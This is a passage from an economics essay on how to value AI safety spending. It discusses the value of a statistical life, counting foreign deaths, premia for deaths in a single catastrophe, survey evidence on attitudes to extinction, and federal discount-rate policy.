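A background danger that could kill everyone affects the value of AI safety spending differently from one that would make survivors poorer. If an engineered pandemic might end humanity next year, the people whom the spending protects from AI might not live to benefit. Jones suggests accounting for such dangers by giving the future less weight, and expects the change to be small if these other risks are small.

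### Turning deaths into lost consumption

Martin and Pindyck's 2015 model treats disasters as losses of consumption, although a pandemic or an AI catastrophe would mainly kill people. Their later paper deals with deaths directly. The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed about 4% to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on GDP, so counting only lost output would leave out most of the harm.

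The later paper uses the VSL to convert deaths into an equally bad fall in consumption. If the VSL is seven times lifetime consumption and η is 2, one death is as bad as an 88% fall in that person's consumption. An event that killed 5% of the population would be as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption, or 21% if η is 4. Martin and Pindyck conclude that society should be willing to give up 10% or more of its consumption every year to end the threat of major pandemics. Part of that willingness comes from the background risk of severe economic slumps.

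The conversion becomes less believable as the death toll rises. With η at 4, killing 80% of people would be only as bad as a 62% fall in everyone's consumption. The model uses the VSL to set the loss from each death but puts no limit on the harm of extreme poverty. It also assumes that the wealth of the dead passes to heirs or other survivors, but extinction would leave no one to inherit it.

### Was the number ever meant for extinction?

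Critics object that officials adopted the VSL to compare crash barriers and pollution limits, and that workers who accepted higher pay for dangerous jobs were not putting a price on human extinction. The totals can also look absurd. Martin and Pindyck observe that the VSL multiplied by a country's population can easily exceed the present value of its GDP over the next 40 years. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives come to $3,400 trillion, which is more than the country could pay to save itself, since 40 years of GDP at today's level would be about $1,240 trillion.

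The best defence of using the value of a statistical life (VSL) for a risk to everyone is that it applies to the change in each person's own chance of dying, however many others share the danger. Martin and Pindyck defend their use of the VSL this way, since even a severe pandemic gives each individual only a small probability of death. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, a safety programme cuts each person's risk by 0.055 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,800, which is close to the risks behind the VSL and within the EPA's rough limit of 1 in 1,000. In their less cautious case, the chance of catastrophe falls by 0.5 percentage points and each person's risk by about 1 in 360, which is outside that limit. Even then, in the $2 million example, multiplying the VSL by the change in risk would overstate what a person would pay by less than 2% if they had a lifetime to pay.

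The reply defends the VSL as a price for each person's own safety. It doesn't show that workers' choices about dangerous jobs measure what they would pay to protect their children, their country or people not yet born. A roofer who takes a risk for higher pay expects that his family would outlive him if he died at work, but extinction would kill them too.

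## Whose lives count, and at what value?

A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill about 183 million Americans, fewer than one victim in 25. Shulman and Thornley count those Americans and nobody else. In their cautious case the package prevents 181,500 expected American deaths, and by the same arithmetic it would prevent 5 million worldwide. Whether the other 4.8 million belong in an American cost-benefit analysis depends on who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses the analyst adds up. (Standing could also extend to people not yet born, but the figures here leave them out.)

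### Harm outside the United States

The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which agencies now follow again, tells them to focus on citizens and residents of the United States. Agencies may also estimate effects abroad if they report them separately, according to the passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Should U.S. Government Cost-Benefit Analysis Look Outside the U.S.?* (2014). The 2023 version let agencies include effects on foreigners living abroad in their main estimate in some cases, as Febrizio, Hay and Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) explains. It also asked for a supplementary estimate covering only Americans, unless the agency had no practical way to separate effects on Americans from effects on foreigners.

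Climate policy provides the precedent for counting harm to people in other countries. The Biden administration included such harm in its social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Shulman and Thornley point out that this choice can change the result for rules on power plants and vehicles. The EPA was already counting worldwide benefits under President Obama. Conversable Economist, drawing on a paper by the economists Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi, calls that a clear departure from established practice, because presidents have told agencies to consider benefits to the American people.

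Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014) cites the legal scholars Eric Posner and Jonathan Masur, who argue that whether to count benefits to foreigners is a policy decision, not a matter of economic method. When the EPA makes that decision for carbon, it still has to follow the Clean Air Act, which is mainly about pollution's effects on the United States. Congress sets an AI safety budget directly, so it could count those benefits or leave them out.

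An official peer reviewer of the 2023 draft wanted the main analysis to remain domestic. In *Advice on Guidance*, the reviewer accepts that Americans might pay something to have lives counted globally if this made international agreements more likely, but warns that the gain would depend on uncertain negotiation and compliance. That is a fair reply to the argument that counting foreign lives serves American interests, but it doesn't answer the moral argument for counting them. The moral argument is stronger when American companies create the danger and the victims abroad have no say in what those companies build.

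### Sharing the cost

A government that counts only its own citizens can still have reason to help pay for a worldwide measure. Shulman and Thornley imagine one that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. Under their cautious assumptions, that cut is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the country should not fund it alone but should contribute if other governments cover at least $354 billion. Cost sharing also improves the return on measures that already pass a cost-benefit test. If others paid half of the $400 billion package, its benefit-cost ratio for Americans would rise from 1.6 to 3.2.

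A measure that prevents a worldwide catastrophe protects every country at once, so a group of countries should add up what each would pay for it and compare the total with the cost. This reasoning applies even if no government cares about foreigners. The obstacle, which Chevalier raised about Jones's model, is that each country gets the protection whether or not it contributes.

### Values in other countries

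To add up what countries would pay, analysts need a VSL for each one, and most countries have few reliable studies or none. The usual solution is to adjust the American figure for income:

local VSL = US VSL × (local income / US income)^elasticity

The elasticity is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. For a country with a tenth of US income, an elasticity of 1.0 reduces the VSL from $14.2 million to $1.42 million. At 1.5, the multiplier is 0.1^1.5, or about 0.032, so the VSL falls to about $0.45 million.

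| Income relative to the US | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1.0 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | $10.0 million | $7.1 million | $5.0 million |
| One-tenth | $4.5 million | $1.42 million | $0.45 million |
| One-fiftieth | $2.0 million | $0.28 million | $0.04 million |

Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, pooled 953 estimates from 68 labour market studies. They found that the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life was 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1.0 elsewhere, and chose 1.0 to extrapolate the US value to other countries. Starting from a US value of $9.6 million, they calculated averages of $107,000 for low-income countries, $420,000 for lower-middle-income, $1.2 million for upper-middle-income and $6.4 million for high-income ones. Values for individual countries ranged from $45,000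 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda. Their later analysis of surveys, *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, produced similar elasticities of about 0.55 for affluent countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

The wage data cover 13 countries outside the United States, of which only India and Pakistan were not high-income. The foreign estimates averaged $15.6 million, more than the American ones, although the foreign workers earned less. Viscusi and Masterman attribute this to publication bias, since researchers abroad tend to judge whether an estimate is believable by comparing it with American results.

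Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, prefer an income elasticity of 1.5 for the value of a statistical life (VSL) in low- and middle-income countries. Americans will give up about 1.7% of average yearly income to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, but Robinson and colleagues expect poorer people to pay a smaller share because food and other necessities take up more of their budgets. The paper sets a minimum VSL of 20 times average income, roughly what a typical adult has left to earn. It also recommends testing two simpler values, 160 times and 100 times average income.

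The evidence for an elasticity of 1.5 is thin. Robinson and colleagues averaged 15 estimates, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.6, after excluding 12 others as implausibly high or low. All the studies came from countries that are now middle- or high-income. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, January 2026) gives interim values for the World Health Organization. Robinson co-wrote it, but its values use an elasticity of 1.0.

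Official values can differ for reasons other than income. Britain's transport ministry used a VSL of $2.3 million in 2015, while Viscusi and Masterman's formula gave $7.4 million for the UK. European agencies rely mostly on surveys, which tend to produce lower values than the wage data most American agencies use. Under Shulman and Thornley's method, with a population of 69 million, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk would be worth about $45 billion to Britain at the ministry's 2015 value and $144 billion at the formula's value.

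### The worldwide total

Pega and colleagues put the average value of a statistical life (VSL) across 7.99 billion people at $3.76 million, and the American VSL at $13.4 million. Both figures are in international dollars, which adjust for lower prices in poorer countries. The table applies each figure to a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, with the benefit discounted at 7% a year for ten years.

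| Whose deaths count | Value per death | Present value of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | $7 million | $646 billion |
| Americans | $13.4 million | $1.2 trillion |
| Everyone, at national values | $3.76 million on average | $9.6 trillion |
| Everyone, at one value | $7 million | $17.8 trillion |
| Everyone, at the American value | $13.4 million | $34 trillion |

If each life is valued at its own country's figure, Americans account for less than 4% of the deaths but about 13% of the benefit. If countries shared the $400 billion package in proportion to their benefits, the United States would pay about $52 billion. An elasticity of 1.0 also makes each country's benefit proportional to its national income. The United States would need partners with a combined income of at least 55% of its own to make the $1 trillion measure worthwhile, and the European Union alone would be enough.

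Counting deaths worldwide, rather than only American deaths, can change whether a small programme justifies its cost. If only American deaths count, a $10 billion programme needs to cut risk by 1 in 136,000, and on Jones's curve it falls far short. Counting deaths worldwide lowers the requirement to about 1 in 950,000, which the programme just meets, but the margin is too small to rely on. Robinson and colleagues note that India's income per person in 2015 was $6,060 in international dollars but only $1,600 at market exchange rates. Using market rates would therefore shrink the worldwide benefit, and the programme would again fall short.

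### Should a poor person's life count for less?

If the value placed on a life has an income elasticity of 1.0, one American death counts as much as ten deaths in a country with a tenth of US income. At 1.5, it counts as much as 32. Many people find this repugnant, since being poor doesn't make anyone's life matter less.

The defence of using lower values in poorer countries is that the VSL measures what people would give up from their own budgets. A poor country that spent as though each life were worth $14.2 million would have to take money from food, schools or clinics that its citizens value more. This is a good reason to use local values when people pay for their own protection, but a poor one when the United States pays, because the low figure reflects how little money the beneficiaries have, and their money is not being spent.

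One alternative is to use the same value for everyone. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* values every death in the world at $7 million. Removing 1% of the risk that superforecasters assign to an AI catastrophe by 2050 is then worth $216.9 billion, compared with $8.4 billion if only American lives count. The post says it isn't clear who would value the reduction at the larger sum, since the US government doesn't usually pay as much to save foreign lives as American ones.

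A common value of $3.76 million per life avoids that problem, because it gives the same worldwide total as separate national values if the catastrophe kills the same share of people everywhere. But a US government that applied this value only to American deaths would value Shulman and Thornley's cautious case at $347 billion, which is less than the package costs.

The other alternative is distributional weights, which make a dollar count for more when it goes to someone poorer. The 2023 circular suggested weights with an exponent of 1.4, while still requiring an unweighted estimate. If US income is the reference point, a dollar of benefit in a country with a tenth of that income counts as about 25 dollars (10^1.4). A local VSL of $1.42 million becomes $36 million, two and a half times the American value, while one of $0.45 million becomes $11 million. Weights therefore give lives in both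 countries equal value only when the exponent matches the income elasticity of the VSL. Analysts must weight costs in the same way, so the weights cancel if the poor country pays for its own protection.

When governments fund research that prevents a catastrophe altogether, their choices about whose lives to count and how to value them affect the size of the budget but not who survives, because the research protects rich and poor together. Those choices could affect who survives if the money bought protective equipment or vaccines, which governments have to send to some places before others.

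### Children and the old

Analysts can allow for age by valuing years of life instead of deaths. They divide the VSL by the number of years an average adult has left, then multiply by the years each victim would lose. If the VSL is $14.2 million and the average adult has 40 years left, each year is worth $355,000. A ten-year-old with 70 years left then counts for about $25 million, and an 80-year-old with nine years left for about $3.2 million.

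Robinson and colleagues treat this as a rough approximation with little support from theory or evidence. Some studies suggest that the value is about twice as high for children as for adults, and that it peaks in middle age for workers, but the results are inconsistent. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* also calls the evidence on age ambiguous.

In February 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had doubled the value of a statistical life for anyone under 18, to as much as $26 million. The commission now uses one value for all ages again. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026), the commission thought the doubling made its rules easier to overturn in court and might lead it to neglect measures that protect older people.

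An AI catastrophe would probably kill people of all ages, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths makes little difference unless the dollar value of a year also changes. Shulman and Thornley change that value when they check their result at $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY). They estimate that the death of every American would mean the loss of 14.6 billion years of life, or about 44 years per person. At $100,000 a year, that values each life at about $4.4 million instead of $7 million, so the benefit falls from $646 billion to $412 billion. A QALY is supposed to count a year of poor health as less than a full year, but their formula doesn't adjust for poor health. An adjustment of just 3% would bring the benefit below the package's $400 billion cost.

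Age matters more when a measure delays life-saving AI. In the earlier example, a six-month delay led to 550,000 extra American deaths. If those people had ten years left on average, they would lose 5.5 million years of life, fewer than the 8 million the package would save in the cautious case.

### Dreaded deaths and higher incomes

Some ways of dying may deserve a higher VSL because they are worse than others. The UK Treasury and the EPA have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer, and Shulman and Thornley suggest the same for nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. The right premium for an AI catastrophe is hard to determine because nobody knows how it would kill people. Robinson and colleagues also report that official guidance and research reviews generally find enough evidence to adjust the VSL for income but not for most other differences. A premium of 50% would raise the package's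 cautious ratio from 1.6 to 2.4, which is a modest change compared with the 22-fold disagreement about what safety spending achieves.

Rising incomes could have a larger effect. Pega and colleagues project that the global average value of a statistical life (VSL) will reach $9.77 million by 2100 as countries get richer, and AI might speed this up. Ten years of 10% annual growth would multiply income by about 2.6, which would raise the American VSL from $14.2 million to about $23 million if its income elasticity is 0.5, or $37 million if it is 1.0.

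That doesn't justify a proportional increase in spending now, because today's taxpayers aren't rich yet. For the person with $2 million in the earlier example, staying alive is worth 2.5 units of utility. If AI tripled their later wealth, staying alive would be worth about 2.8 units, so they would pay only about 13% more of today's money to protect it, unless they could borrow against their future wealth. Most of the rise in their VSL would come from each dollar mattering less once they were rich. For the same reason, faster growth tends to raise the discount rate, which offsets much of the higher VSL.

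## Should deaths in one catastrophe count for more than the same deaths spread out?

A 1% chance that 1,000 people die together amounts to ten expected deaths, and so do 1,000 separate 1% risks, one for each person. Standard cost-benefit analysis values removing either risk equally, because it multiplies expected deaths by the VSL regardless of whether the deaths happen together. Some people regard the shared risk as worse and would add a catastrophe premium, which is extra weight for deaths that occur in one event.

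*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) gives an example on each side. The US president and vice president don't travel together, so that one crash can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four planes is defective but not which one. He thought they should all take the same plane. Each person's chance of dying is the same however they split up, but if they fly together, almost certainly nobody will have to mourn the others. The right choice seems to depend on how the deaths affect the survivors.

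### How fast a small exponent takes over

The usual way to add a premium is to raise the number of deaths to a power:

harm = deaths^a

If a is 1, every death counts equally. If a is above 1, each death counts for more when others die in the same event. An analyst can then multiply the weighted deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL) to get a dollar figure.

If a = 1.2, a thousand deaths together count as 1,000^1.2, or about 3,980, so a 1% chance of them scores about 40. The separate risks will kill about ten people, which scores 10^1.2, or about 16. The shared risk is therefore two and a half times as bad, which many people might accept. But the extra weight on each death keeps growing with the death toll. The table shows how much each death in an event counts relative to a lone death, then applies the weight for 190 million deaths to Shulman and Thornley's package.

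| Exponent | Weight per death, 30 die | Weight per death, 1,000 die | Weight per death, 190 million die | Package's cautious benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 45 | 73 |
| 2 | 30 | 1,000 | 190 million | about 300 million |

An exponent of 1.16 multiplies the benefit by about 22, which is as large as the gap between Jones's estimate of what safety spending achieves and Shulman and Thornley's. On Jones's curve, where preventing an expected death costs $26 million, an exponent of about 1.03 is enough for the first dollars spent to break even before discounting, and no survey about train crashes could be precise enough to distinguish 1.03 from 1.

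The result also depends on what the analyst treats as one event. Rheinberger and Treich's definition doesn't specify whether the deaths must share a cause, a time or a place. The weight of 45 compares each death in a catastrophe with a lone death. About 3 million Americans die in an ordinary year, so if the analyst instead adds up all deaths in a year, one more ordinary death already carries a weight of about 24 with an exponent of 1.2. Each death in the catastrophe then counts only about twice as much as an ordinary one. Counting foreign victims raises the weight. In an event that kills 5 billion people, each death counts 87 times as much as a lone one.

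### Fair risks and large disasters

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a premium for catastrophes with three problems that Rheinberger and Treich reproduce. The first has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200, so each causes 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would deal with the first problem first, because he thinks losing 200 million people is far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. If each death toll is raised to the power of 1.2 and multiplied by its probability, the problems score about 9,100, 660 and 580.

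An older result in decision theory counts against him. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that anyone who prefers to share risks fairly must also accept catastrophes. Two people are enough to see why. Suppose they face independent risks of death p and q, and let h(1) and h(2) be the harm from one death and from two. The chance that both die is pq, and the chance that exactly one dies is p + q − 2pq. The expected harm is therefore:

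(p + q) × h(1) + pq × [h(2) − 2h(1)]

Sharing the risk more equally leaves the expected number of deaths, p + q, unchanged but raises the chance that both people die, pq. If one person is certain to die and the other is safe, pq is 0. If each has a 50% chance of dying, pq is 0.25. Someone who prefers the equal risks because they cause less expected harm must think two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one, so that h(2) is less than twice h(1). With an exponent of 1.2, two deaths are 2.3 times as bad as one, so a government using the formula would choose certain death for one person over a 50% chance of dying for each.

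The formula can also lead a government to overrule everyone it is trying to protect. Suppose it must choose between a 1% risk that 1,000 people all die together and a separate 2% risk to each of them. All 1,000 would choose the shared risk, because it halves their chance of dying. But with an exponent of 1.2, the shared risk scores 40 and the separate risks about 37, so the government would choose the separate risks and cause ten more expected deaths. Supporters of a premium therefore have to argue that how deaths are distributed matters apart from each person's own chance of dying. But Rheinberger and Treich point out that outcomes are most equal when either everybody dies or nobody does, so a government that dislikes unequal outcomes may prefer the shared risk.

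Keeney's result applies less well to AI than to factories or roads, because it assumes that each person's risk is independent, and an AI catastrophe would threaten nearly everyone at once. Lowering that danger doesn't make risks less equal, so a government could care about fairness and still spend heavily on reducing it. Fairness and preventing catastrophe conflict again when the money comes from programmes for people in unusual danger, such as miners. With a premium of 45, a tiny reduction in everyone's risk could outweigh a large reduction in theirs.

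### Surveys about accidents

In most surveys, people don't give extra weight to deaths that happen in one catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Respondents accepted catastrophes in 13 of them and were averse to catastrophes in three, and the other three results were mixed.

In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) surveyed people about the London Underground. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 222 respondents compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident with the same number in separate accidents. The single accident seemed worse to 20% of them, and the separate accidents seemed worse to 67%. When they had to spend a safety budget on preventing either large accidents or small ones, 23% chose the large ones.

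The respondents valued safety on the Underground well above safety on the roads. Jones-Lee and Loomes attribute the whole difference to control, voluntariness and responsibility, not to the possibility of a large accident. Passengers don't control the train, and most people similarly have no say in how companies build AI, so the finding could support a higher VSL for AI deaths, but one that stays the same however many people die.

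In a 1984 study by Paul Slovic and colleagues, several hundred students chose between reducing accidents that kill one person and reducing accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. Swedish researchers found in 2012 that the public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths. Among public administrators, about 40% would have put large accidents first, about 40% small ones, and the rest had no preference.

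Several of the 19 results may have more to do with fairness than with the size of a disaster. In one experiment by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, a health officer has a limited supply of serum for 100 islanders. Sharing it equally leaves everyone with a 10% chance of dying. Giving it all to the 50 northerners leaves them with a 5% chance and the southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 respondents shared it equally. The review counts this as accepting catastrophe, because the number of deaths varies more when everyone has the same risk. But the respondents can hardly have noticed such a small difference, a standard deviation of 3.0 deaths instead of 2.96, and were instead refusing to favour the northerners.

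Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, got the opposite answer to a similar question. They asked whether society should let one unidentified person in 100 die for certain or expose all 100 to independent 1-in-100 risks, which carry a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of 118 respondents, 100 chose the certain death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 respondents chose the independent risks.

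Wording can reverse people's answers too. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves exactly 200 of them, and another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves none. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When James Druckman later mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain programme.

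The kind of danger may matter as well. One choice experiment found strong aversion to catastrophe for nuclear accidents. Another, by Rheinberger, found the reverse for road accidents and estimated an exponent of 0.84. If that figure held for 190 million deaths, each would count for about a twentieth of a death on its own, and the cautious ratio for Shulman and Thornley's package would fall from 1.6 to less than 0.1. Neither that exponent nor one of 1.2 taken from small accidents is a sound basis for valuing 190 million deaths, because most of these studies asked about fewer than 1,000 lives.

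Some psychologists attribute the pattern to psychophysical numbing, an inability to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths. If they are right, the survey answers may reflect a limit of imagination more than a considered view that deaths in a disaster matter less. The surveys would then be weaker evidence against a premium, but they still wouldn't be evidence for one.

### How people judge extinction

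A few studies examine far larger disasters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked them from best to worst in that order. The researchers then asked those people which step was worse, from nobody dying to 80%, or from 80% to everyone. Someone who chooses the second step regards extinction as uniquely bad.

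| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Among Oxford students, the share was 37% without extra information and 77% with the happy future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and tend to overlook what comes afterwards. (In the US sample, the increase for sterilisation was too small to rule out chance.)

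These answers don't show whether people want a moderate premium. With an exponent of 1.2, killing 80% of humanity is already 77% as bad as killing everyone, so a person who used that formula would still say the first 80% of deaths were worse than the last 20%. Their answer would change only if the exponent exceeded about 3.1. We can use the study to learn whether people see something special in the very last deaths, but not to distinguish someone who wants no premium from someone who wants a factor of 45.

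People's spending priorities are another clue. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of American respondents agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median respondent would spend 11% of global income on it. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

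The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, or about 0.5% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. An American's chance of dying in a car crash is about 0.1% a decade. Expected deaths alone are therefore enough to rank extinction above car crashes, without giving extra weight to deaths in a catastrophe.

The same researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be before it became the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. In a later experiment, they had some respondents first consider a danger to everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median answer from 20% to 9.5% but did not significantly change how respondents divided resources between extinction and other problems. The size of a disaster seems to have little influence on the priority people give it, so these surveys are a poor basis for choosing an exponent.

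### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Regulators in some countries set stricter rules for large accidents. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), regards the danger from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year (*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*).

Suppose 5,000 people live near such a site. HSE separately limits the yearly risk of death for any member of the public to 1 in 10,000, which alone would allow 0.5 expected deaths a year among them. An accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes only 0.01 expected deaths a year. The rule for large accidents can therefore be much stricter than the individual limit.

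HSE based the figure on a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the danger to people living around the industrial plants to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so it can hardly apply to AI.

The Dutch limit for industrial sites is stricter still. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives it as a formula for the yearly probability of an accident that kills n people or more:

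probability ≤ 0.001 / n²

An accident that kills ten people may happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 no more than once in 10 million. For 50 deaths the limit is once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times as strict as the British limit. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer, so harm in the formula rises with the square of the number of deaths (the exponent of 2 in the table above). Local authorities may allow higher risks if they give reasons.

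Dutch flood-defence experts proposed a different test, which adds three standard deviations to the expected yearly deaths. TU Delft compares a system that has a 1% yearly chance of killing one person with one that has a 0.01% chance of killing 100. Both cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the first scores about 0.3 on the test and the second about 3.

None of these rules gives a usable price for preventing an AI catastrophe. Applied to 5 billion deaths, the Dutch formula would allow a yearly probability of about 4 in 10²³. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI by 2030 is more than a million billion times higher. Under the formula, any technology that could conceivably lead to disaster would be unacceptable, and a government couldn't use it to work out how much to pay for a safer one. Rheinberger and Treich object that tolerability limits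 lack a sound theoretical basis even for ordinary accidents.

HSE doesn't apply its own principle rigidly either. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, says that its policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, which cause concern only because of the number of people who might die together. It asks companies to take cheap precautions against these risks voluntarily. Yet HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* tells inspectors to consider large numbers of deaths "in one go" when they judge whether a precaution costs grossly more than it is worth. This is a kind of premium, but the guidance gives no figure for it that could be applied to AI.

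### Harms that come with scale

A pure premium gives extra weight to deaths because they happen together. According to Rheinberger and Treich, Posner used one when he valued each life at $28 million to reflect the horror of extinction. With 12 billion people alive in 2100, the total came to $336 quadrillion. In the asteroid calculation described earlier, he valued each life at $50,000, or 560 times less, which shows how arbitrary a premium for horror can be.

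Large disasters also do damage that scattered deaths don't. When 1,000 people die in separate accidents, hospitals stay open and courts settle the claims, but if half a country dies in a month, the power may fail, farms may lack fuel, and people may die of illnesses that doctors could easily have treated. Rheinberger and Treich note that courts would probably not be working after a large asteroid impact. These harms justify placing a higher value on preventing the disaster, but an analyst can estimate them directly instead of using an exponent on the number of deaths to account for them.

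Doing so gives a much smaller adjustment. Suppose a catastrophe kills 190 million of 340 million Americans and each survivor loses half their lifetime wealth. For the person with $2 million in the earlier example, being alive would then be worth 2 units of utility instead of 2.5, which is one-fifth of the loss from dying. Across 150 million survivors, these losses would be as bad as 30 million more deaths. Including them raises the total harm by about 16% and the package's cautious ratio from 1.6 to 1.9.

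If the collapse went on to kill every survivor, the toll would rise from 190 million to 340 million, a factor of 1.8. Harm to people now alive therefore can't justify a multiplier above 1.8, or raise the cautious ratio above 2.9, unless survivors would be worse off than the dead. By the same reasoning, Sunstein's claim has a limit. The 200 million deaths in his comparison are about two-thirds of the US population at the time, so harm to living Americans could make them at most 1.5 million times as bad as 200 deaths.

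Counting only deaths can understate the harm by a larger factor in smaller disasters. If a catastrophe kills a tenth of the population, damage to the other nine-tenths could in principle make the total harm ten times the harm from the deaths alone. For extinction the factor is exactly 1, because nobody survives to live in poverty, grieve or do without a government. Extinction also leaves nobody to rebuild, but that loss falls on people not yet born.

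## Which discount rate applies, and how much does it change the answer?

Discounting at 7% a year cuts the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case from $1.27 trillion to $646 billion. At 2%, the rate for most new federal rules in 2024, the same benefit would be worth $1.04 trillion. US agencies have moved from 7% to 2% and back within three years.

### Why a later benefit counts for less

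At a discount rate of r, a dollar due in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)^t dollars today. Economists justify a positive rate in two ways, which lead to different values.

The consumption rate reflects people's preference for having things sooner. Someone who lends to the government at 3% above inflation gives up $100 of goods today for $103 of goods next year, so analysts usually estimate this rate from government bonds. The return on capital is what the money could have earned elsewhere. If a company would have turned the same $100 into $107, a safety programme that displaces the company's investment costs society $107 next year. The return on capital is higher than the consumption rate because taxes take part of the return before it reaches savers, and because business investment is risky.

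Most public spending displaces some consumption and some investment. The "shadow price of capital" method converts the lost investment into the consumption it would have produced, then discounts everything at the consumption rate. A dollar invested at 7% forever yields seven cents a year, which is worth 0.07/0.03, or $2.33, when discounted at 3%. If a quarter of the $400 billion package displaced such investment, its cost in lost consumption would be $533 billion, still less than its benefits of $945 billion at 3%. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) accepts that the method is conceptually correct but doubts that agencies could apply it consistently.

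Governments can also build a rate from assumptions about welfare, using a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is pure time preference, the extra weight given to the present only because it comes first. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η, as in Martin and Pindyck's model, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If people will be richer in 2036, a dollar then will matter less to them than a dollar now. Britain uses this approach and, as Cordes explains, assumes a ρ of 1.5%, an η of 1.0 and growth of 2.0%, which gives a discount rate of 3.5%. With an η of 2, the rate would be 5.5%.

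### From 7% to 2% and back

OMB originally recommended a discount rate of 10%, then lowered it to 7% in 1992, defining the 7% as a pretax return. Cordes treats it as an after-tax return, which would imply a nominal pretax market interest rate of about 14%, so his conversion counts tax twice. Circular A-4, issued in 2003, had agencies report results at both 7%, for the return on capital, and 3%, for the consumption rate.

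In 2023 OMB replaced both rates with a single default. Febrizio and colleagues record that the draft proposed 1.7% and the final version raised it to 2.0%. According to the National Law Review, OMB dropped the 7% rate to reflect advances in economics. The new circular also set rates that decline over time, from 2.0% for effects before 2080 to 1.1% for effects in 2164–2172.

The schedule declines because the right rate is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Averaging the two present values is equivalent to discounting at 2.8% for a benefit ten years away, but at only 1.7% for one a century away. At 5%, the distant benefit is worth almost nothing today, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case. The declining schedule makes no difference for a danger from AI in the next few decades.

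Many economists welcomed the revision. In its response to almost 4,500 public comments, OMB (2023) quoted a group of 102 economists who thought the changes would bring federal methods closer to current research. A summary on the American Economic Association's website quotes another group, which expected the new discounting guidance to "substantially improve US regulatory analysis".

*What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (Blomquist 2025) collects the comments of the nine official peer reviewers, who were less comfortable with the draft's 1.7%. Several thought the decimal place implied false precision. Christina Romer and Cordes pointed out that central banks had held interest rates down for much of the period used for the estimate. Blomquist, one of the reviewers, argued that many people face much higher rates than the government does, and wanted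 a default rate at least twice the draft's.

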